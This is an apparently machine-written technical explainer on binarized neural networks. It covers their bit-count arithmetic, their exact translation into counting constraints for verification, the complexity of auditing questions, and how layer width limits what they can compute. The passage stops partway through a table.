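# Binarized neural networks: what they can compute, and why width decides how hard they are to check

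## What a binarized neural network is and what one may want to know about it

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and hidden activations each take one of two values, usually −1 and +1. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design to reduce the memory and energy a network needs. The restriction also makes these networks unusually easy to analyse exactly. If the inputs are binary too, the whole network is a Boolean function, a rule that turns one string of bits into another, and questions about its behaviour become questions of logic. Some of these questions take little computation to answer, while others take far too much to be practical. The amount depends far more on the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, than on the number of layers.

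### From a weighted sum to a bit count

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. All neurons in a layer take the same list, but each has its own weights, and their activations form the list for the next layer. A forward pass is this computation from the input, such as the pixels of an image, to the output layer, whose numbers score the possible answers. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterward.

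In a BNN a hidden layer with n inputs and m neurons has an m × n table W of weights, all −1 or +1. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, write the computation for an input x in three steps:

z = W·x + b

z′ = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

y = sign(z′)

The first line is each neuron's weighted sum plus its constant b. The second is batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each sum using a mean μ and a spread σ collected during training and two learned numbers, γ and β. These are all constants after training, so the step only moves the point where the sign changes and, if γ is negative, reverses the direction of the change. The third line keeps only the sign. Courbariaux and colleagues map a value of exactly 0 to +1, while Marzouk and colleagues map it to −1, so anyone who translates a trained network into logic has to know which rule its code follows.

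The output layer has no sign function. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition in which this layer computes one real-valued score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

A neuron with five inputs shows how the restriction changes the arithmetic. We write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0.

| Input | Value | Weight | Product | Value as bit | Weight as bit | XNOR |
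|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The products add up to +1. The last column gives the same sum without multiplication. XNOR gives 1 when two bits agree and 0 when they differ, and a product is +1 exactly when the bits agree. If p of n rows agree, the sum is p − (n − p), or 2p − n. Here p is 3, so the sum is 2·3 − 5 = 1. A processor therefore needs only an XNOR and a popcount, an instruction that counts the ones in a string of bits.

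The sign function then outputs 1 if 2p − 5 is at least 0, which for a whole number p means p ≥ 3. If batch normalization moved the threshold on the sum from 0 to 2, the condition would become p ≥ 4. In both cases the neuron computes a counting constraint, meaning that it outputs 1 exactly when at least R of its literals are true. A literal is an input or its negation, and a weight of −1 negates the input. The literals of this neuron are x1, x2, ¬x3, x4 and ¬x5, and its cardinality threshold R is 3. Much of the literature calls this rule a "reified cardinality constraint".

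Ordinary images are not binary, since a grey pixel usually has 256 levels. Courbariaux and colleagues split each pixel into its eight bits, compute a binary product for each bit position, and add the eight results with factors 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. First-layer neurons then compare a weighted total with a threshold, whereas binary inputs would need only a count. Exact analysis is simplest when the inputs are already bits, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) define BNNs that way.

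### Where the design came from

Most earlier work had used binary values for only some of the computation. BinaryConnect, a 2015 method by Courbariaux and two co-authors, restricted the weights to two values but left the activations at full precision. Other groups had run fully binary networks but had not used the binary values during training. The 2016 design binarized both weights and activations, during training and when running the trained network.

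Training keeps a real-valued copy of every weight but uses only its sign in the forward pass. Small corrections to the copy can add up until the sign flips. Because the sign function has zero gradient almost everywhere, the backward pass treats it as the identity for values between −1 and +1 and sets the gradient to zero outside that range.

One of the 2016 networks classifies MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each. Its weights, about 37 million in total, take up 147 megabytes at 32 bits each and 4.6 megabytes at one bit each. Moving data also takes more energy than computing with it. Courbariaux and colleagues cite figures for an older generation of chips, in which a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and fetching 64 bits from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600. They expected large energy savings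 from these figures but did not measure any.

On a graphics card, their XNOR code multiplied large binary matrices 23 times faster than nearly identical code without the bit operations. It was 3.4 times faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's own tuned library, which is probably the fairer comparison. The loss of accuracy depended on the task. On MNIST, the lowest error with binarization was 0.96%, while the best non-binarized network they compared it with had an error of 0.94%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 10.15% and 7.62%.

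This trade suits embedded devices, where a model has to run constantly on little power. *Learning 1-Bit LiDAR-based Localization with Auxiliary Objective* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a binarized network called BiLoc that estimates a vehicle's position and orientation from laser scans. The vehicle needs that estimate at every moment, and BiLoc shares the on-board computer with the vehicle's other software.

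### Which current models are binarized in this sense

"One-bit" is now a common label for language models, but the best-known models with that label are not BNNs. Their weights take only a few values, while their activations can take many more. Microsoft's two-billion-parameter BitNet b1.58 2B4T has weights of −1, 0 and +1 but 8-bit activations (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*). The AF1 method, from *All for 1-Bit* (2026), compresses existing language models to one bit per weight and does not compress their activations.

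The company PrismML restricts the weights further. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model small enough for a phone, at 3.9 gigabytes, and the smaller variant has only −1 and +1 as weights. But each group of weights also has a 16-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per weight. Inputs from different groups can therefore contribute different amounts to the same sum, so the sum is no longer a count. The newest Bonsai model, from November 2026, has three-valued weights, as the title of PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* indicates.

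A third weight value adds little difficulty to exact analysis. A weight of 0 removes an input from the count, and the neuron still computes a counting constraint over the remaining inputs. Zeros are common in practice. Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, measured 29 ternary language models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. The main difficulty comes from the activations. An 8-bit activation has up to 256 possible values, so a neuron adds quantities of many sizes and outputs another such quantity, whereas a BNN neuron outputs a single bit.

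Reducing the activations of language models to a few bits is hard because some of them are extremely large, as *BWLA* (2026) documents. *BWLA* aims for nearly one-bit weights with low-bit activations and still describes the combination as a demanding challenge. *BWTA*, by Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a BNN, with binary weights and activations of −1, 0 and +1. They kept the zero because, in one of their training runs, about 57% of the entries in one matrix were at the zero level just before the step to two values, which forced each of them to one of the two. Even this scheme does not meet the definition of a BNN, so the theorems and measurements for BNNs do not carry over directly to one-bit language models.

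Other networks do use one bit for both weights and activations. Ding and colleagues point to FINN, a Xilinx tool that runs fully binarized layers on reconfigurable chips. BiLoc also uses one bit for both, but it multiplies each channel's output by a scale factor. Yin and colleagues note that other designs add real-valued shortcuts, which are connections that carry unrounded numbers around a layer. A positive scale factor directly before the sign function can be removed by dividing the threshold by it. But once a shortcut adds a real number to the sum, the count of matching bits no longer determines the neuron's output. Whether an exact method applies to a published "BNN" therefore depends on such details between the sum and the sign function.

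Some recent small networks fit the strict definition closely. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) train networks in which every node's value is exactly −1 or +1. The trained networks are typically equivalent to ones whose nonzero weights are also −1 or +1. Instead of using gradients, they treat each neuron's rule as a constraint and search for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. In one experiment, they tried to recover five-layer logic circuits on 32-bit strings from examples, and 256 examples appeared to be enough.

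### Width and depth

The width of a BNN is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. Its first-layer width is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. The MNIST network above has width 4,096 and depth 3. Some authors include the output layer in the depth, so a "depth-2" network in a proof by Marzouk and colleagues has one hidden layer and is a depth-1 network in this report.

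Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, are wide even though they have few weights. Such a layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Each filter produces a separate output bit at each position, and each bit counts as a neuron. In the CIFAR-10 network of Courbariaux and colleagues, the first layer has 128 filters of 3 × 3 and produces maps of 28 × 28 values, so it has 128 × 28 × 28 = 100,352 neurons but only a few thousand weights.

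Counting every position makes sense because later layers depend on the input only through these bits. A first hidden layer of 3 neurons can produce at most 8 different patterns, however many inputs the network has. With w neurons the limit is 2^w, which is too large to matter in practice when w is 100,352.

### What an auditor asks

Test-set accuracy measures how a network performs on the inputs someone collected. An auditor wants to know how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried, and most of the auditor's questions reduce to four. The five-input neuron is small enough that we can answer all four by hand. Its literals are x1, x2, ¬x3, x4 and ¬x5, it needs at least three of them to be true, and the input 10110 makes exactly three true.

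One may want to know whether some input produces a given output, usually under a condition on the input. For example, the neuron can output 1 when x1 and x4 are both 0, but this requires the other three literals to be true, so the only such input is 01000. One can ask the same kind of question to check whether a network allows a combination of input and output that a safety specification forbids.

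Yang and colleagues define a BNN as ε-robust at a given input if flipping at most ε of its bits never changes the output. The neuron is not robust at 10110 even for ε = 1, because flipping x1 leaves two true literals and changes the output.

One may want to know how many inputs fail, which is more informative than whether any do. Of the five single-bit changes to 10110, three change the output (those to x1, x4 and x5). Yang and colleagues argue that, because training is a statistical process, one should expect some failing inputs, so learning that at least one exists may be of little use. A yes-or-no check labels a network "not robust" whether it fails on one nearby input in a million or on half of them. Researchers have also counted inputs to study fairness and to detect Trojan attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a network.

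One may want to know which features caused a decision. One exact answer is a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values fix the decision whatever the other features are. For the neuron at 10110, {x1, x4, x5} is a sufficient reason because those three values make three literals true. It is also minimal, because if any member is removed, the features outside the set can change the decision. Izza and colleagues call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation and point out that one decision can have exponentially many of them. Another answer is the SHAP value, which is a feature's average effect on the output over all subsets of the other features.

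### Grades of difficulty

For one neuron, counting literals is enough to answer all four questions. In a network, the output of one count feeds the next, and trying every input, though always possible in principle, soon becomes impractical. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels has about 80 million variants with at most three flipped pixels, and more than 10^22 with at most ten. Complexity theory classifies problems by whether a method much better than such a search exists. Below, n is the size of the problem, here the network together with the input in question.

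- P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Checking whether a BNN gives a certain output on one given input is in P, because a single forward pass does it.
- NP contains the yes/no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. "Does a failing input exist?" is in NP: the failing input is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for everything in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.
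- #P (read "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many failing inputs there are. Theorists generally regard it as much harder than NP.

The other three grades measure the effect of one parameter k of the problem, such as the width, separately from n.

- XP means time n^g(k), where g is some function of k alone. For each fixed k this is polynomial, but the exponent can grow with k.
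- FPT, for fixed-parameter tractable, means time g(k) times a fixed power of n. The parameter can make the problem slower but cannot raise the exponent.
- Para-NP-hard means that the problem stays NP-hard even when k is a constant, so keeping k small is not enough to make it easy.

The gap between XP and FPT is large even for modest n and k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes n^k steps takes 10^30, while one that takes 2^k · n steps takes about a million.

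Computing exact SHAP values for a BNN illustrates all three parameterized grades. Marzouk and colleagues proved that the problem is para-NP-hard when the parameter is depth, and that it is already hard with one hidden layer. The problem is in XP when the parameter is width, and in FPT when the parameters are width and the cardinality threshold R together.

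## Rewriting a trained network as counting constraints

A hidden neuron in a trained BNN computes sign(γ(s + b − μ)/σ + β), where s is the sum of its weighted inputs, so it only compares s with a fixed number. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) used this fact to write a whole network exactly as a Boolean formula. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) independently reached the same result by treating the network as a circuit.

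### From batch normalization to R

Assume that inputs and weights are −1 or +1, that σ is positive and that sign(0) is +1. The neuron then outputs +1 when γ(s + b − μ)/σ + β ≥ 0. For positive γ, solving for s gives

s ≥ t, where t = μ − b − βσ/γ.

If γ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the condition becomes s ≤ t. If γ is 0, the output is sign(β) for every input.

The next step replaces the sum with a count. When p of the n literals are true, s = 2p − n, so s ≥ t means p ≥ (n + t)/2. Since p is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up (written ⌈ ⌉) without changing the condition:

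for γ > 0, R = ⌈(n + t)/2⌉.

For negative γ the condition is p ≤ (n + t)/2, an upper limit on the number of true literals. That is the same as a lower limit on the number of false ones, n − p ≥ (n − t)/2. So we negate every literal and use

for γ < 0, R = ⌈(n − t)/2⌉.

If R is 0 or less, the neuron always outputs 1, and if R is greater than n, it never does. If some weights are 0, n counts only the nonzero ones. Software usually stores a variance instead of σ and adds a small constant before taking the square root, so σ has to include that constant. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses 0.00001.

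Some networks, including those of Jia and Rinard, use activations of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. The sum is then p − N, where N is the number of negative weights, and for positive γ the threshold becomes R = ⌈t + N⌉. Yang and colleagues call the two notations interchangeable, which is true as long as one also converts the constants.

Chip designers use the same algebra to save hardware. *FINN* (2016) replaces normalization and sign with one comparison, which uses 6 lookup tables (small logic units on a reconfigurable chip) instead of 40 lookup tables, 55 flip-flops and 2 arithmetic blocks. A deployed network may therefore contain only thresholds, with no batch normalization.

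### Two neurons worked through

An example neuron has six inputs, weights +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, and the invented values b = 0.5, μ = 0.3, σ = 2, γ = 0.5 and β = −0.2.

t = 0.3 − 0.5 + (0.2 · 2)/0.5 = 0.6

(n + t)/2 = (6 + 0.6)/2 = 3.3, so R = 4

The neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least four of x1, x2, ¬x3, x4, ¬x5 and x6 are true. The input 110110 makes four of them true, so s = 2, and the original formula gives 0.5 · (2 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 − 0.2 = 0.35, which is positive. Flipping x1 leaves three true literals, so s = 0 and the formula gives −0.15. The output therefore changes, as the threshold of four requires.

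Now change γ to −0.5 and keep everything else.

t = 0.3 − 0.5 − (0.2 · 2)/0.5 = −1

(n − t)/2 = (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, so R = 4

This neuron outputs 1 when at least four of ¬x1, ¬x2, x3, ¬x4, x5 and ¬x6 are true. For the input 000110, exactly four are true and s = −2. The original formula gives −0.5 · (−2 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 − 0.2 = 0.25, which is again positive.

Forgetting to reverse the inequality gives s ≥ −1, or "at least three of the original literals", which produces the wrong output on all 64 inputs. This mistake appears in published papers. *ReBNet* (2017) equates Sign(αy − β) with Sign(y − β/α), which is false for negative α. The 2018 paper by Narodytska and colleagues changes the rounding for a negative scale but keeps the direction of the inequality.

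*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) separates the two cases correctly in one equation, but the next equation uses "at least" for both and subtracts N where it should add it. In the paper's three-input example, the correct rule is "at least two of three", but the printed formula gives a threshold of 0, so the neuron always outputs 1. These errors are probably on the page and not in the code, but anyone who implements the printed formula will copy them.

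### Joining the neurons

The network's formula requires every neuron's constraint to hold. Each constraint must work in both directions, setting the hidden bit to 1 if the count reaches R and to 0 if it does not. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses such two-way constraints throughout. Each input then fixes all the hidden bits, so counting the formula's solutions is the same as counting inputs. Translating the constraints into clauses for a SAT solver is a separate step.

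Convolutional networks often include max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring sums. If pooling comes before normalization and γ is positive, the largest sum reaches t exactly when at least one sum does. As *FINN* points out, pooling then becomes a logical OR of the neurons' output bits. If γ is negative, the OR becomes an AND, because the largest sum is at most t exactly when all the sums are.

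### Inputs that are not bits

With 8-bit pixels, the first layer still tests whether s ≥ t, but each term of the sum can be any whole number from −255 to 255. The test is then a linear inequality over whole numbers, and it does not become a count even if the pixels are split into bits, as Courbariaux and colleagues do. Integer-programming solvers accept such inequalities directly. Standard methods can also convert them to logic, though Jia and Rinard warn that the conversion is typically computationally demanding. Later layers receive bits and need no special treatment.

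Most designers avoid the problem by making the inputs coarser before training. Cheng and colleagues reduced each MNIST pixel to one bit and each pixel of their traffic-sign images to three bits. Narodytska and colleagues added a layer to their 2020 networks that normalizes each pixel separately and takes its sign.

A question about grey levels then translates exactly into one about bits. Suppose a pixel becomes 1 at level 100 or above, and the auditor allows changes of up to 5 levels. A pixel at 130 stays 1 under any allowed change, while a pixel at 97 can become either value, so its bit is free. If a solver finds a failing bit pattern, the auditor can turn it into an actual image by choosing an allowed grey level for each bit.

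Jia and Rinard keep more detail. They round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step and write the level in "thermometer" bits, so that level 3 out of 4 is 1110. Every bit adds the same amount to the level, so the neuron still computes a count once t is divided by the step. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used a step of 0.61 for the convolutional networks, slightly more than twice the largest allowed change of 0.3. A change of that size crosses at most one rounding boundary, so checking robustness requires at most one free bit per pixel.

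Finer inputs may also improve accuracy. With a step of 0.1, one of their fully connected networks reached 97.14% on MNIST, compared with 95.2% for an earlier network of the same shape with one-bit inputs. The two networks also differed in their last layer and training, so the inputs may explain only part of the gap.

In all these schemes, the rounding has to be part of the deployed network. If the auditor adds it afterward, the analysis applies to a different function from the one deployed.

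### Comparing classes

An auditor seldom needs the output layer's scores themselves. What matters is which class has the higher one. Let class A have weights a_j and constant q_A, let class B have weights c_j and constant q_B, and let h_j be the hidden activations. Class A scores at least as high as class B when

Σ (a_j − c_j) · h_j ≥ q_B − q_A.

Each difference a_j − c_j is −2, 0 or 2. Hidden neurons to which both classes give the same weight drop out, and dividing by 2 leaves a counting constraint over the m neurons that remain:

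R = ⌈m/2 + (q_B − q_A)/4⌉.

Suppose the weights for A are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and those for B are +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, with q_A = 0.5 and q_B = −0.1. The weights differ at positions 2, 4 and 5, so m = 3 and R = ⌈1.5 − 0.15⌉ = 2. Class A beats class B when at least two of h2, h4 and ¬h5 are true. With ten classes, encoding "the network chooses A" requires nine such constraints, one for each other class.

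Three details can complicate this comparison.

- Output weights of 0 make some differences −1 or 1 while others remain −2 or 2. Narodytska and colleagues handle this by counting a literal twice where its coefficient is 2.
- Batch normalization in the output layer can give each class its own scale, and the comparison is then a linear inequality with arbitrary coefficients. Jia and Rinard trained with one shared scale instead. On CIFAR-10 a small network reached 55.22% that way and 54.74% with separate scales, each from a single run, so the restriction seems to cost little or nothing.
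- Two scores can be equal. The 2018 encoding by Narodytska and colleagues assumes that this never happens, while Jia and Rinard count an attack as successful only if a wrong class scores strictly higher. If the deployed code chooses the lowest-numbered class in a tie, the constraints have to follow that rule.

### When the formula describes a different network

The convention for sign(0) matters whenever a sum can land exactly on the threshold. If sign(0) is −1, the threshold for positive γ is the smallest whole number strictly greater than (n + t)/2. For a six-input neuron with t = 0, this raises R from 3 to 4 and changes the output on 20 of the 64 possible inputs. For a 1,000-input neuron, it would still change the output on about 2.5% of random inputs. Learned normalization values rarely put t exactly on a possible sum, so the convention matters most in networks without them. One of the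 three traffic-sign networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has only binary parameters and is probably one of these.

Software libraries differ in how they map 0, and some include more than one convention. In Larq, a library for binarized networks, the sign function maps 0 to +1, while the step function maps 0 to the lower of its two values. The library bitorch also offers both conventions. PyTorch's *torch.sign* maps 0 to 0, which is not a legal activation.

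Rounding R the wrong way has a similar effect. The chip design in *A GPU-Outperforming FPGA Accelerator Architecture for Binary Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) rounds each threshold to the nearest whole number. The worked neuron with positive γ would get 3 instead of 4 from its value of 3.3, and its output would change on 20 of 64 inputs. The formula with R = 4 would then describe the trained network correctly but not the chip. If the fractional parts are evenly spread, about half of all neurons get a threshold that is one too low.

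If the deployed code still evaluates the normalization formula, floating-point rounding can put the result on the wrong side of 0 when t is extremely close to a possible value of the sum s. The sum itself is a whole number and normally exact. Real-valued inputs are riskier, because the computed sum then depends on the order of addition. Jia and Rinard note that, for real-valued networks, such discrepancies make it possible to construct adversarial examples against networks that an exact verifier had declared robust.

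Other changes come from adapting a network to hardware:

- *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) describes fixing γ = 1 and β = 0 when running the network as typical. If training learned other values, the thresholds move. In the worked neuron with positive γ, R would again drop from 4 to 3.
- *FINN* pads image borders with −1 or +1 because its activations have no zero. A network trained with zero padding then computes different counts along the border.
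- *Optimizing data-flow in Binary Neural Networks* (2023) accumulates counts in 8-bit integers that stop at their maximum. A neuron whose count exceeds that limit need not follow its rule "at least R".

### Checking the translation

A neuron with n binary inputs has only n + 1 possible sums. An auditor can run every sum through the deployed normalization and sign code to see where the output changes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this takes about a million evaluations. The test catches errors in the direction of the inequality, the rounding, the handling of sign(0) and the floating-point evaluation, provided it runs on the deployed hardware.

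Finding errors in the weights, the padding or the input rounding requires comparing the whole deployed network with its logical version. The auditor runs both on test images and random inputs and compares every hidden bit as well as the final class, since one wrong bit among hundreds may leave the class unchanged. Giving each layer of the logical version the bits that the deployed network produced in the previous layer keeps one faulty layer from making all later ones look faulty too.

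Agreement on samples is limited evidence. If the two versions agree on 1,000 random inputs, they disagree on less than about 0.3% of such inputs, with 95% confidence. But suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and R = 600, and the formula uses 599 instead. The neuron's output then changes on fewer than one random input in ten billion. Sampling would almost certainly miss this error, but a solver searching for a failing input could find one of those inputs.

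If the solver reports a failing input, the auditor can check it with one forward pass through the deployed network. There is no equally simple test for the answer that no failing input exists, so that answer is only as reliable as the translation. When the deployed version has its own known thresholds, the auditor can write both versions as formulas and use a solver to look for an input on which they differ. If there is none, the two networks agree on every input. Narodytska and colleagues set up this equivalence check in 2018.

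## Working out what a given width and depth can compute

The counting constraints of a trained network describe what it computes with its current weights, while its layer sizes limit what it could compute with any weights. If the first hidden layer is narrow, the network cannot compute some simple functions no matter how many layers follow, and an auditor can rule those functions out without running a solver. A single hidden layer can compute every Boolean function if it is wide enough, but for most functions the required width grows almost as fast as the number of possible inputs.

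### One hidden layer is enough for binary inputs

*Universal Approximation Theorems of Fully Connected Binarized Neural Networks* (Yayla, Günzel and colleagues, 2021) proves that a BNN with one hidden layer can compute any function of n bits exactly, even one with real-valued outputs. The construction gives each of the N = 2^n input patterns its own hidden neuron. The neuron's weights are the pattern written with −1 and +1, and its cardinality threshold is n. All n literals are true only if the input equals the pattern, so every input turns on exactly one neuron.

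The output layer has real weights v_j. On pattern j, neuron j has activation +1 and all the others have −1. If S is the sum of all the weights, the output is therefore 2v_j − S, which has to equal the desired value f_j. Adding the N equations gives S in terms of F, the sum of all desired values, and then

v_j = (f_j − F/(N − 2))/2.

For the exclusive-or of two bits, the desired values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so F = 2 and the weights are −1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2. Their sum S is −1, and the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The formula fails only for n = 1, where N − 2 is 0, and in that case Yayla and colleagues add a third neuron that is always on.

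A yes/no function needs fewer neurons. One hidden neuron for each pattern whose answer is "yes" is enough, plus an output neuron that tests whether any of them is on. If more than half the patterns have the answer "yes", we can instead use one hidden neuron for each "no" pattern and test whether they are all off. Either way, the network needs at most 2^(n−1) hidden neurons, or 512 for n = 10, and all its weights are −1 or +1.

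Real-valued functions don't require real output weights either. Yayla and colleagues approximate each output weight by a fraction z/q, with a common denominator q. They replace the hidden neuron it applies to with |z| copies, each with output weight −1 or +1, and multiply the final sum by 1/q. With q = 100, an output weight of 0.37 takes 37 copies, so more precise output weights require a wider last hidden layer.

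### Real-valued inputs need a second hidden layer

The same theorem does not hold for real inputs. Take a smooth, ridge-shaped function of two inputs that equals 1 wherever x1 = 0 and falls to 0 at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1. Yayla and colleagues look at only four points: a1 = (0, 1) and a2 = (0, −1) on the ridge, and b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (−1, 0) off it.

A first-layer neuron h compares ±x1 ± x2 with a threshold. If both weights are +1, the sum is 1 at a1 and b1, and −1 at a2 and b2. If the weights are +1 and −1, the sum is 1 at a2 and b1, and −1 at a1 and b2. The other two choices only reverse the signs. Each point on the ridge therefore shares its sum with a point off it, which gives

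h(a1) + h(a2) = h(b1) + h(b2).

The network's output g is a weighted sum of such neurons, so it satisfies the same identity. This means the four errors, 1 − g(a1), 1 − g(a2), g(b1) and g(b2), add up to exactly 2. They cannot all be below 1/2, so the network is off by at least 1/2 at one of the points, however many neurons it has, and does no better than a network that always outputs 1/2.

Thresholding the output also cannot separate the points on the ridge from those off it. If g were at least t at both points on the ridge and below t at both points off it, the two sides of the identity would differ.

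This happens because no weight can be zero. A neuron with weights 1 and 0 would depend only on x1, and two such neurons, testing x1 ≥ −1/2 and x1 ≤ 1/2, would separate the four points. The proof uses only the input values −1, 0 and 1, so it covers images with as few as three grey levels if a single weight applies to each pixel's whole level. It does not cover inputs in which every bit has its own weight.

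With two hidden layers, a BNN can approximate any Lipschitz function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed factor λ times the distance moved. The proof by Yayla and colleagues cuts the region into small cells:

- Choose n linearly independent directions whose entries are all −1 or +1, for example (1, 1, …, 1) and the vectors that differ from it in one entry.
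- For each direction, place a row of first-layer neurons with evenly spaced thresholds. Together their outputs show which cell contains the input.
- Make the cells smaller than ε/λ across, so that the function varies by less than ε within each.
- The first layer's output is now a string of bits. A second hidden layer with one neuron per cell can assign any value to each cell, as in the construction for binary inputs.

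With ten inputs and nine thresholds per direction, the first layer has only 90 neurons but can divide the input space into up to ten billion cells, so the network that the theorem guarantees may be too large to build.

Similar results exist for other low-precision networks, but their neurons pass on more than one bit. In *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Park, Park and Hwang (2024) studied networks that round every sum and activation to a fixed-point number. They proved that weights of −1 and 1 are enough to represent every function from fixed-point inputs to fixed-point outputs, with common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0. These networks also have high-precision constants, and each neuron can skip some of its inputs. When the weights are fixed-point numbers too, even the identity works as an activation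 function, because rounding the sums already makes the network nonlinear.

In *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025) restricted the weights to −1, 0 and 1 but left the activations unrounded. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. They proved that the maximum number of regions grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as it does for ordinary networks. For two inputs and five layers of 60 neurons, their lower bound on this maximum is 10^4, compared with 30^8, or about 7 × 10^11, for unrestricted weights. Squaring the width or doubling the depth of the restricted network roughly makes up the difference. Because these are only lower bounds, the true maxima could be closer together. Counting linear regions also does not transfer to BNNs, because the sign function makes their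 output constant on each region.

### How wide a single layer must be

A counting argument shows how much the construction with 2^(n−1) neurons could be improved. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, and a network of a given size has only so many settings. A hidden neuron has 2^n possible weight patterns and n + 2 thresholds that matter, from 0 (always on) to n + 1 (always off). With w hidden neurons, the output neuron has 2^w weight patterns and w + 2 thresholds. To represent every function, the number of settings must be at least the number of functions:

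(2^n · (n + 2))^w · 2^w · (w + 2) ≥ 2^(2^n).

Taking logarithms gives w · (n + 1 + log2(n + 2)) + log2(w + 2) ≥ 2^n, so w must be at least about 2^n/n. For n = 10, the smallest w that satisfies the inequality is 70.

This count overstates the number of different functions, because many settings give the same one. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change the function. Flipping the sign of an output weight has the same effect as negating the hidden neuron, and the negation of "at least R literals are true" is also a counting constraint. We can therefore fix all output weights at +1 and choose w hidden neurons, with repetition and in any order, from the n · 2^n + 2 different ones. For n = 10 there are 10,242 such neurons, and the lower bound on w rises to 133. For large n, the bound becomes roughly 2^n/log2(n). The simple construction with 512 neurons is therefore within a factor of four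 of the smallest possible width at n = 10.

Adding layers can reduce the number of neurons a network needs, but hardly the number of weights. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n bits to one bit, so a network needs about 2^n bits of weights and thresholds to represent a typical one, at any depth. Each weight is one bit and each threshold is a few more. The MNIST network of Courbariaux and colleagues has about 37 million weights. Since 2^26 is about 67 million, a network of that size can represent only a vanishing share of the functions of 26 bits. But a typical function is a table of random answers, which nobody wants a network to learn. For functions with some structure, where the neurons are matters as well as how many there are.

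### What a narrow first layer rules out

Suppose a network with w neurons in its first hidden layer has to decide whether two m-bit strings x and y are equal. Each neuron counts its true literals, and this count is the sum of a count from x and a count from y. The count from x is a whole number from 0 to m. The first layer therefore depends on x only through w such counts, one per neuron, which have at most (m + 1)^w combinations of values.

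If (m + 1)^w is smaller than 2^m, two different strings x and x′ must have the same partial sums. Now compare the inputs (x, x) and (x′, x). Every first-layer neuron gives the same output on both, and so does everything after it. But the strings are equal in the first case and different in the second, so the network is wrong on one of the two inputs. An exact test of equality therefore requires

(m + 1)^w ≥ 2^m, or w ≥ m/log2(m + 1).

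For m = 32, this gives w ≥ 32/5.04, so the network needs at least 7 neurons. The argument also holds if some weights are 0. If none are, the bound is slightly stronger, because flipping one bit of x changes every partial sum by exactly 1. Whether each sum is even or odd then depends only on whether x has an even number of ones. For m = 32, this leaves at most 17^w + 16^w combinations, which is too few for w = 7, so the network needs at least 8 neurons.

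Testing equality takes more neurons because the weights are restricted. With unrestricted weights, a network can treat x and y as whole numbers by giving their bits the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. One neuron tests whether x − y ≥ 0, another tests whether x − y ≤ 0, and both are on exactly when the strings are equal. Two neurons are therefore enough for strings of any length m, but for m = 32 their largest weight is 2^31.

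Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, found explicit designs with weights −1, 0 and 1 that come close to the lower bound. They work with the differences d_i = x_i − y_i, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. The idea is to find a few sums of these differences that are all 0 only if every d_i is 0. For eight-bit strings, four sums are enough:

| Sum | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | d5 | d6 | d7 | d8 |
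|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
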